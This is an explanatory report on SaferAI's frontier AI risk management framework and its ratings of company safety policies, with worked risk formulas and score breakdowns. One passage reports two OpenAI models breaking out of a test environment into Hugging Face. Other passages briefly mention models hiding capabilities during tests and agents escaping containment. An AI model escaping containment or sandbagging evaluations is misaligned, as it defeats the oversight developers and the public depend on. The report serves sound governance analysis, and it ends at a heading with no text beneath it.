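# SaferAI's frontier AI risk management framework and its ratings of AI companies

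## What SaferAI took from established risk management, and why

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that studies how developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, manage the dangers of their products. Siméon Campos founded it and sits on its board. According to his OECD profile page, he is also a technical expert at ISO/IEC, the main international standards bodies, and at CEN-CENELEC, their European counterparts. SaferAI's central proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (February 2025), adapts methods from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries for AI developers. SaferAI also rates AI companies against criteria it derived from this framework.

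SaferAI rates company safety policies, which explain how a developer will manage severe risks from its own models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. A typical policy names the dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards they require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the best-known early policies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, agreed to publish their own before the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's later study of these policies, reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

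### From promise to legal document

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but two laws have since given the policies legal weight. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which are roughly the most powerful ones. A provider can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office a policy that meets the code's risk management criteria.

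The duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaching them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement for advanced models went ahead on schedule, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Staffing may matter more than the size of the fines. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had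 36 people when enforcement began.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy that also covers models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law also gives developers a reason to keep their policies vague, because they write the policies themselves and precise commitments are easier to break.

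California is in the first phase of implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi wrote with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, lists basic choices the state faces at this stage, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their policies should be. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's under transparency, safety policies and incident reporting.

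### What SaferAI found missing

Campos and colleagues began by observing that the companies had mostly written their policies from scratch. The policies seldom cited the risk management literature and departed from its norms without explanation. The companies did not define a risk tolerance, the maximum level of risk a developer will accept. They did little to estimate risks numerically, even roughly, and had no systematic way of looking for them.

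SaferAI worried most about the missing risk tolerance. Without a fixed limit, each new model can be somewhat more dangerous than the last, and its safeguards somewhat less adequate, without any single release clearly going too far.

This diagnosis takes up one paragraph of the paper and relies on two earlier analyses, one by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and one by SaferAI. It describes the policies as they stood in early 2025. SaferAI published the policy-by-policy evidence later, with its ratings.

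### Where the four components come from

SaferAI first drew on a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who compared risk management standards and identified five steps that most industries share. An organisation starts with planning, which means setting the context, the budget, the acceptable level of risk and people's responsibilities. It then identifies risks and their sources, analyses how likely and serious they are, and treats them by choosing and carrying out a response. The last step, control and monitoring, involves checking whether the response works.

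SaferAI's other template was the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2023. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The SaferAI framework has four components as well, and they line up like this:

| SaferAI component | Raz and Hillson's steps | NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Identification | Map |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Analysis, plus the acceptable level of risk from Planning | Measure |
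| Risk treatment | Treatment, plus Control and monitoring | Manage |
| Risk governance | Roles and responsibilities from Planning | Govern |

Raz and Hillson set the acceptable level of risk at the start, but Campos and colleagues set it after identifying the risks because the unit depends on the risk, such as money lost for a cyberattack or deaths for a biological attack. They include monitoring in risk treatment because both are meant to keep risk under the limit. They also follow NIST in making governance a separate component because, they argue, AI has little regulation and immature risk practices.

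SaferAI's framework takes little from the international standards it cites. Campos and colleagues list the same three ISO/IEC standards in the first version of their paper, dated 10 February 2025, and in the later revision. They take their definition of risk identification from ISO/IEC 31010, on risk assessment techniques. They mention the other two, ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, only as documents the field could draw on.

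Neither version of the framework lists ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, in its references. The framework connects to it through ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, as Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues explain in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025).

SaferAI has since explained why it does not follow ISO 31000 more closely. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many product safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer the Guide 51 definition because the risks of advanced AI fall on society as well as on the developer.

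In ISO 31000, "treating" a risk can mean passing it to somebody else or accepting it. A company that buys insurance against lawsuits has therefore treated its risk, even though the public is no safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) excludes transfer and acceptance for this reason. SaferAI keeps the word "treatment" but defines it as measures that reduce risk, so in substance it agrees with Guide 51.

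### Who takes the risk and who checks it

The governance component draws most on ordinary corporate practice. Its main reference on how managers should make decisions is COSO's 2017 guidance on enterprise risk management, which means managing risk across a whole company. COSO is a US body sponsored by accounting and finance associations. Campos and colleagues cite the guidance for the idea that a named senior manager should own each risk, that a senior committee should handle risk decisions, and that changes in risk should be reported upward quickly.

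Suppose a company sells packaged salads and worries most about bacterial contamination. The head of production is the *risk owner*. She is accountable for contamination and decides whether to keep a line running or throw away a batch. The *chief risk officer* leaves those decisions to her, but is responsible for making sure that someone has estimated the danger, that limits exist, and that she has heard the case against her plan. A *central risk function*, often a small team, works under him. It tracks test results, questions her reasoning and prepares figures for the board.

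*Internal audit* checks whether this happens in practice, for instance by comparing the refrigeration logs with a thermometer. The auditors are employees, but they report to a committee of the board, so the head of production cannot suppress their findings. A *board risk committee*, or in many companies the audit committee, oversees the senior managers.

The person who knows a production line best should not also be the one who checks it, because she has orders to fill and is inclined to believe the test result she wants. Campos and colleagues expect deadlines and performance targets to take priority over safety if no separate person challenges decisions, and they think the whole process can end up being done only for show without independent auditors. They also warn that managers at each level tend to pass on good news and hold back bad, so the people at the top underestimate the risk. Their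 remedy includes what aviation calls a just culture, in which staff can report problems without fear of punishment. They argue that an AI developer needs one because a junior employee may be the first to notice a new danger.

US law requires listed companies to have audit committees and outside auditors, and the New York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have internal audit. These rules exist mainly to protect investors. SaferAI wants AI developers to use the same arrangements to guard against harm to people who may never have dealt with the company, which is a more demanding purpose than the original one.

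### How company policies compare with the standards

In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a memo with a more detailed comparison than SaferAI's single paragraph. Ziosi and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and the medical device standard ISO 14971. Three of the 23 authors, including Campos, worked at SaferAI, so the memo is weak as independent confirmation of SaferAI's view.

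Established risk management standards describe a procedure for finding risks, while AI companies' safety policies tend to start from a fixed list, such as chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies rarely justify their thresholds. They measure what a model can do but don't use the results to estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, and it is unclear whether the same danger level means the same thing in different domains. Most also don't specify whether the people responsible will have enough resources to do the job.

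The memo is less critical than SaferAI had been of AI companies' record on borrowing from other fields. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens, and Meta consults outside experts to look for new risks.

Ziosi and colleagues also found practices in the company policies that the standards lack. Some policies set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. Anthropic and Microsoft run a lighter test first and a thorough one only if the first raises concern. Meta ties its thresholds directly to a decision to stop development, withhold the model or release it.

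Established risk management standards are fairly abstract, and ISO reviews its own only every five years. They also start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A developer that adopted the ISO standards wholesale would probably have an orderly process but little idea of what to test. That is a point in favour of SaferAI's mixed design, which draws on recent writing on AI policy for its rule that a dangerous capability must trigger a set level of protection.

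### Are other industries a fair model?

Aircraft became safer partly because investigators found the causes of crashes and somebody then changed a rule or a part. AI developers may not be able to learn from failures in this way, because some AI harms, such as an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over an autonomous system, could be global or irreversible. This is the main reason to doubt that the methods will transfer, and Stelling and colleagues raise it themselves. They add that capabilities may arrive before safeguards do, that competition rewards speed, and that a model might hide what it can do during a test, which no reactor does.

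Under SaferAI's framework, a developer maps out possible harms, sets its limits and prepares safeguards before the final training run, when there is still time to build strong security and less pressure from release dates. The developer then keeps monitoring the system during training because an AI system, unlike an aircraft on the ground, might cause harm before anyone deploys it.

Starting earlier seems right, because an industry whose first accident could be catastrophic needs foresight more than others do, though it does not supply the missing data. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many pumps have failed, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted bioweapons. Campos and colleagues concede that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how harms would occur, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk under the limit.

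Touzet and colleagues identify a further obstacle. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can give such guarantees when they have designed a system part by part. AI developers train their models instead, and have little insight into why a model does what it does. The paper proposes research into AI systems that people can prove safe, but for now such guarantees are largely unavailable for AI.

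Since SaferAI wrote its framework, AI has begun to cause accidents that people can recover from. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least for cyber risks, the old method of learning from accidents may now be possible, provided that companies report them to somebody outside, as the framework asks. The early signs for reporting are poor. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

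## How a developer would carry out the framework

A developer that follows SaferAI's framework first works out how its model could cause serious harm. It then sets a limit on the risk, chooses measurements that show when the model is getting close to that limit, and builds safeguards to stay below it. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it halts development until they are.

### Finding the risks

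Campos and colleagues would have a developer start with risks already described in catalogues such as MIT's AI Risk Repository. The developer may leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and must record the reason.

Catalogues of known risks leave out dangers that nobody has noticed yet, so the developer also needs *open-ended red teaming*, in which experts probe the model for new risks without keeping to set categories. For example, the ability to read very long inputs can create a new risk. A model that learned nothing dangerous about pathogens in training might still help with a biological weapon if the user pastes in the right papers, so an estimate of its risk based only on its training would be too low. Both staff and outsiders should do this testing, and the developer should promise not to suppress what they find.

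The developer then does *risk modelling*, which means breaking the path from a capability to a harm into steps that somebody can estimate. Nuclear engineers use two kinds of diagram for this. An *event tree* starts with one event and branches forward, depending on whether each later step succeeds or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

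Suppose the harm is ransomware that shuts down a hospital. An event tree might begin with a criminal group using a model to search the hospital's software for flaws. It then branches on whether the group finds a flaw, whether the staff notice the intrusion, and whether the backups work. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome. The fault tree begins with the shutdown, which requires a break-in *and* failed backups. The break-in could come through a software flaw *or* a stolen password. A model that writes convincing phishing emails raises the risk through the password branch even if it can't find software flaws, and a developer that drew only the event tree would miss this.

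Nobody can model every path, so developers should start with the most severe and probable ones.

### Setting the limit

Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance that combines a probability and a severity, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, which would be very lax as an actual limit.

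SaferAI thinks regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as happens in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft manufacturers, decides that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours.

AI had no regulator to set a risk tolerance when SaferAI wrote the framework, so Campos and colleagues tell developers to set and publish their own for now, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. This is a weak substitute, partly because separate limits add up. If five developers each accept an independent 1% chance of a disaster per year, society faces about a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster per year. The framework defines the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, and no company can keep the total within that limit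 alone.

A developer divides its total risk tolerance among different dangers. One that wants a very good coding model might allot more of the tolerance to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other dangers.

### Turning the limit into thresholds

A developer can't directly measure the yearly probability that a model will cause a disaster, so it uses indicators it can measure. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, usually a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of misuse attempts they block. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the corresponding KCI threshold.

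Campos and colleagues illustrate the framework with a fictional rule about Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. The five-level security scale describes how well a model is protected against theft, which matters because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. The rule doesn't address misuse by paying customers, so a real developer would need a second key control indicator (KCI) for that.

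The threshold was also closer than it may have looked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as the framework, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 60% later that year.

In an invented example, criminals make ten independent attempts a year to cause $500 million in damage with a model's help. Without safeguards, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9% a year. If the tolerance is 1% a year, the developer can't release the model without safeguards. Safeguards that block 80% of the attempts would cut the chance per attempt to 0.1% and the yearly risk to just under 1%.

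Now a stronger model doubles the chance per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt, without safeguards | Share of attempts blocked | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 80% | Just under 1% |
| 1% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 90% | Just under 1% |

Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of attempts that get through. If the danger doubled again, the figure would have to rise to 95%.

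In general, if *p* is the chance per attempt without safeguards, *b* the share blocked and *n* the number of attempts, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *b*))ⁿ

The developer uses the KRI to estimate *p* and the KCI to measure *b*. For a given number of attempts, any two of the tolerance, the KRI and the KCI determine the third. With a tolerance of 1% and the stronger model, the developer must block about 90% of attempts. If it can only block 80%, it can't release the stronger model within that tolerance. If it releases the model anyway, it has accepted a risk of 2% a year, even if nobody wrote that down. Campos and colleagues think developers already set their tolerance this way, through their choice of safeguards, and that outsiders mostly can't see what it is.

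They add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. A developer therefore often has to take the KCI as given and limit the model's capabilities.

Experts have to supply the link between a test score and *p*. A developer could ask a panel which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company. Scores on a test made of such tasks would have a real-world meaning that ordinary benchmark scores lack. Developers should also watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more often or new tools that make existing models more capable.

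### Applying the safeguards

Campos and colleagues divide safeguards into three groups, each with its own KCIs. *Containment measures* control access to the model, for instance by isolating the computers that store it and guarding against disloyal employees. Others are meant to keep an AI agent from escaping. If the developer can't quantify containment, it can use security levels that outsiders audit.

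*Deployment measures* reduce misuse and accidents once people are using the model. They include input and output filters, safety training and checks on customers' identities. A possible key control indicator (KCI) is the number of conversations per month in which a user gets around the safeguards.

A model may eventually become so capable that no test can show it is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer then needs an *assurance process*, which gives positive evidence that the model won't cause harm even though it could. One possible approach is to understand the model's inner workings well enough to detect deception. As of early 2025, no process could give strong assurance for large language models, so the framework accepts a credible plan to develop one, provided the plan states its assumptions. This is a large concession, because a plan doesn't reduce the risk from a model that already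 exists.

The developer keeps measuring both indicators. Its testers should try at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, so that the results give an upper estimate of what the model can do. The developer should repeat the tests as it adds computing power in training, and also at fixed intervals, since new tools and prompting methods can make a finished model more capable. Independent experts should review the tests and be able to run their own.

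If the model crosses a KRI threshold and the safeguards can't reach the matching KCI, development has to stop until they can.

### Timing, records and responsibility

The developer should do most of this work before the final training run, while there is still time to build strong security. It can use *scaling laws*, which predict how a model improves with more computing power, to estimate which thresholds the model will cross, and then prepare the matching safeguards.

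During training, the developer measures the KRIs, checks that the safeguards meet their KCIs and uses red teaming to look for surprises. After release, it can also track misuse in its usage logs. Campos and colleagues suggest setting some thresholds on real incidents, in case the earlier modelling underestimated the risk.

A *risk register* keeps all of this in one place for employees to consult. For each risk, it names the person responsible and gives the risk level of the company's riskiest model before and after safeguards. It also lists the KRIs and KCIs, which KCI each KRI threshold requires, how well the safeguards are working, and a plan with deadlines and resources.

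The framework divides governance into six categories: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, oversight, audit, and transparency. Suppose that a week before launch, the stronger model's safeguards block only 80% of attempts. The risk owner and other senior managers decide what to do under the company's existing go/no-go rules. The chief risk officer and the central risk team challenge their reasoning. A healthy culture makes it safe for the engineer who found the weakness to report it. The board oversees the managers, and auditors test whether the 80% figure is correct. For transparency, the company tells the public about the risks and how it governs them, and reports incidents to a regulator or industry body.

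The chief risk officer has no veto in this arrangement. The rule requires a halt, but unless the board steps in, carrying it out is up to the managers who want to launch the product.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

In the invented example, the result depends on guesses about the chance of success and the number of attempts. With thirty attempts a year instead of ten, blocking 80% would leave a risk of about 3%, three times the tolerance.

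Campos and colleagues admit that such estimates aren't yet rigorous, but SaferAI still prefers rough numbers to none. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and the damage doesn't rise, somebody can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check.

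SaferAI's method estimates the average yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing $2 million in damage, so the average damage is $20 million a year. If AI brings in ten more groups and raises the chance of success to 1.5%, the average rises to $36 million.

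SaferAI and outside cybersecurity experts applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) first estimates each risk without AI, using crime data, case studies and expert review. It then estimates how the risk would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, a test based on real software vulnerabilities.

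For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine experts each gave 50 estimates, discussed them and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation then combined the estimates, taking into account how unsure each expert was.

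The models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every task in the two tests would raise the risk considerably further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but they also tended to ignore the small chance of very large losses in the original estimates, which lowered the average. The falls may therefore be partly an artefact of the method.

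A stronger reason for caution is that eight of the nine results come only from simulated experts. The study compared them with human experts in just one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger. The tests are also a poor match for phishing, which showed the largest increase, since neither measures how well a model can manipulate people.

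Murray and colleagues' risk models leave out safeguards, which is the most important omission for SaferAI's framework. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, because determined attackers can currently get around most protections. They suggest adding the chance that an attacker gets access, which would play the same role as 1 − *b* in the formula above. Without it, their models link a KRI to a level of risk, but a developer can't use them to work out which KCI it needs.

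The models also estimate average damage, while a risk tolerance like SaferAI's limits the chance of an extremely bad year. A 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million has the same average as a certain yearly loss of $5 million, but it carries the risk of a disaster. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the comparisons can help set priorities.

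*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026 by a group led from Oxford, reviews the literature on each stage of risk management. It identifies unsolved problems at every stage, including how to estimate likelihood and severity and how to decide which risks are acceptable. The paper sorts the problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but haven't done it. It names who should work on them but proposes no solutions. Three of its 29 authors worked at SaferAI.

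The second paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), came out of a workshop with 22 experts. It compares SaferAI's approach with one that Jackson and others had designed specifically for setting risk thresholds. The alternative uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how different factors affect each other's probabilities, to estimate whether the danger from AI-enabled cyberattacks has crossed a threshold. It includes defences from the start, whereas SaferAI's cyber models leave them out. However, it can't easily represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other, and it needs many more estimates as it grows. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at SaferAI, so its criticisms of SaferAI's method come partly from people who built it.

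The most damaging criticism is that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover just some of the ways that harm could happen. A lower bound can help a developer decide which safeguard to build first, but showing that the risk is below 1% requires an upper bound. A developer could therefore follow the whole procedure today and still have only expert opinion to support its claim that the risk is within the tolerance.

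Most risk models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. If an attack has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. SaferAI's cyber models partly address this by estimating how likely each step is to succeed once the previous one has. Adding detail doesn't always help, because ten estimates have 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would have to guess at those relationships too.

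Nobody can check these risk models against past AI catastrophes, so Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. Developers already run trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and researchers could compare those results with the experts' predictions for the same step.

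## How SaferAI turns a safety policy into a score

SaferAI rates a company by scoring its safety policy against 65 criteria taken from the framework. Stelling and colleagues did this for twelve companies, producing 780 scores. For each score, they published their reasoning, any relevant quotations from the policy and a suggestion for improvement. The policies run to more than 100 pages, and the explanations to more than 100,000 words.

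The criteria fall under the framework's four components, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The criteria describe what people would expect of a nuclear operator or an airline, and SaferAI calls them aspirational. A company that scores 30% is far from that ideal, but nobody knows how close an AI company could get today.

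### Scoring one criterion

Raters choose from seven possible scores:

| Score | How well the policy covers the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare mention, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderate, with important gaps |
| 75% | Good, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | Exemplary |

The scale has smaller steps at its ends because SaferAI thinks distinguishing nothing from a little requires more precision than distinguishing levels in the middle.

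One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check the reasoning and consistency across companies.

SaferAI gives a company a lower score for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". Google DeepMind, for example, writes only that its defences "may include" security controls such as physical protection and secure storage for its models. It got 25% for defining its containment measures, while Amazon got 90% for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. SaferAI scores this way because it thinks a policy should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which they can't do if the company hasn't decided what it will do.

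On some criteria, SaferAI scores a company on its own description and evidence, and separately on its arrangements for independent verification of its safeguards, then counts the higher score. The verification score hasn't helped any company so far, because none scored above 25% on it.

To do well on criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, a company has to state its risk tolerance for each type of danger. It can describe a scenario instead of giving numbers.

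Meta received 75%. It lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as fully automated break-ins at well-protected companies and "widespread economic damage" from scams. Meta never calls this list a risk tolerance, but SaferAI treated it as one. SaferAI withheld full marks partly because Meta doesn't say how much damage, or how many affected people or companies, would count as "widespread".

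Google DeepMind received 10%. It promises to reduce the risk of "severe harm" to an "acceptable" or "appropriate" level, but doesn't define any of these terms. For misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, it says it has set no criteria for acceptable risk because its work on the subject is exploratory.

SaferAI was arguably generous to Meta, because a risk tolerance should state how much risk of an outcome a company would accept, and naming an outcome to prevent doesn't do that. SaferAI addresses this with two further criteria that require numbers. Meta scored 10% on one, for saying it hoped its policy would encourage research on quantifying risks, and 0% on the other.

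### From 65 scores to one

SaferAI combines the scores in stages, and gives more weight to the items it considers more important. This is how Meta and Google DeepMind arrive at their scores for risk analysis and evaluation:

| Item | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance stated in words | 75% | 10% |
| Risk tolerance stated partly in numbers | 10% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance stated fully in numbers | 0% | 0% |
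| *Average of these three* | 28% | 3% |
| How the company chose its risk tolerance | 0% | 5% |
| *Setting a risk tolerance (80% the average, 20% how the company chose it)* | 22% | 4% |
| Turning the risk tolerance into thresholds | 29% | 30% |
| *Risk analysis and evaluation (35% setting, 65% thresholds)* | 27% | 21% |

Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than Meta on thresholds, which include the key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). Meta scored higher overall because it had written down what it wanted to prevent.

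The weights multiply to make criterion 2.1.1.1 worth about 2.3% of a company's total score, compared with 1.5% if all 65 criteria counted equally. Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion is therefore worth about 1.5 points in the final score, which is more than its overall lead of about one point (21% to 20%). If Google DeepMind had included a list like Meta's, it would probably have scored higher than Meta.

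The last step is a plain average of the four components. The final column below is not SaferAI's own calculation, but it uses SaferAI's scores:

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |

Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. Weighting the four components equally, at 25% each, is a reasonable default, but OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19% and the other three shared the rest equally. Moving a little weight from governance to risk analysis would also put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

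Individual governance criteria also affect the scores. Anthropic gains almost two points over OpenAI because it has an oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI makes up most of that difference because its board has a safety committee, while Anthropic's policy describes no equivalent. A rater who thought one strong oversight body was enough, inside or outside the board, might have scored the two companies about the same.

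The figures are also slightly uncertain. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 35% for governance and Meta 27% for risk analysis in their main results, but 39% and 30% in a detailed appendix. OpenAI leads with governance excluded under either set of figures, but a gap of one or two points between companies is too small to mean much.

Large gaps between companies' scores are much more reliable than small ones. Cohere, which came last with 8%, scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI on all four components, so no weighting of the components could put it ahead of either.

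### Why the 2024 ratings are not comparable

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). Its raters now read only a company's safety policy, but for the first ratings they used everything the company had made public, including research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results).

SaferAI gives three reasons for the change. First, a policy is a commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something a company did once. Anthropic, for instance, published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022, but its policy doesn't mention the practice, so raters couldn't tell whether Anthropic still did it. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, so they had more chances to earn points. Third, model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that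 raters found it hard to treat them consistently.

The 2024 method also had no governance component. SaferAI left it out because good governance improves everything else a company does, so scoring it separately might reward the same strength twice. The current method does have some overlap. When xAI dropped a promise of outside safety testing from its policy in August 2025, it lost points under both risk treatment and governance.

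A score of 2.5 out of 5 in 2024 can't be converted into 50% on the current scale, because the scoring method has changed. A company that had published a lot of safety research but written a thin policy could score much worse under the new method without having changed anything. SaferAI intends to keep the current method, so later rounds should be comparable with this one.

### Promises and conduct

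The narrower method is more consistent, but it leaves out most of the public evidence about what companies do. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its policy to share test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft policy. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final policy, which it published the following month.

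None of this conduct counts against xAI in the ratings. The company scored only 25% for its commitments to share test results, but 75%, the joint highest score, for its promise to tell the public about its models' risks.

The error can also go the other way, since a careful company that writes little down will score too low. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but reply that they chose practices companies ought to describe in public anyway. They see the legal risk of making detailed promises as part of being accountable. This is a good answer to a company that thinks its score is unfair, but it doesn't help a regulator or customer who wants to know which company is safest. SaferAI concedes that outsiders can't find that out without independent audits. It hopes that fines under laws such as California's SB 53 will bring companies' conduct closer to their promises.

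Ratings can also lag behind policy changes. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed.

### Good processes and bad ones

SaferAI checks whether a company has promised a process, but mostly doesn't check whether the process is any good. A company could earn a high score for defining a clear threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if the threshold were so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also promise outside audits and then hire auditors who know little about AI. Stelling and colleagues say that detecting such problems would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work.

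Some criteria come closer to measuring quality. One requires a company to show that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, which should be hard for a company with badly chosen thresholds. But this criterion is worth only about 3% of the total score, so a company could lose every point on it and still rank first.

### Judgement and independence

Reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. On criterion 2.1.1.1, that difference changes the total by about 0.6 points, so two such disagreements could exceed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. SaferAI's researchers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. Whenever a company updated its policy during the study, they rescored it and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. Agreement among colleagues who have seen each other's scores is weaker evidence than agreement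 among people who scored separately. The reasoning SaferAI published is better support for the scores, because anyone who doubts one can check it against the passage.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest. It helped write the safety policy of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked G42 third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose the conflict several times. Even if they scored G42 fairly, the company had an advantage because people who knew what SaferAI considers a good policy helped write its policy.

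G42 did especially well on governance, scoring 90% both for having a risk committee of senior managers and for promising yearly outside audits. Without its governance scores, it would fall from third place to fifth. It did poorly in areas where good practice is less established, and scored close to zero on finding unknown risks and on assurance processes. SaferAI's help didn't bring G42 high marks everywhere, but its rank is still only weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind.

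### An alternative with letter grades

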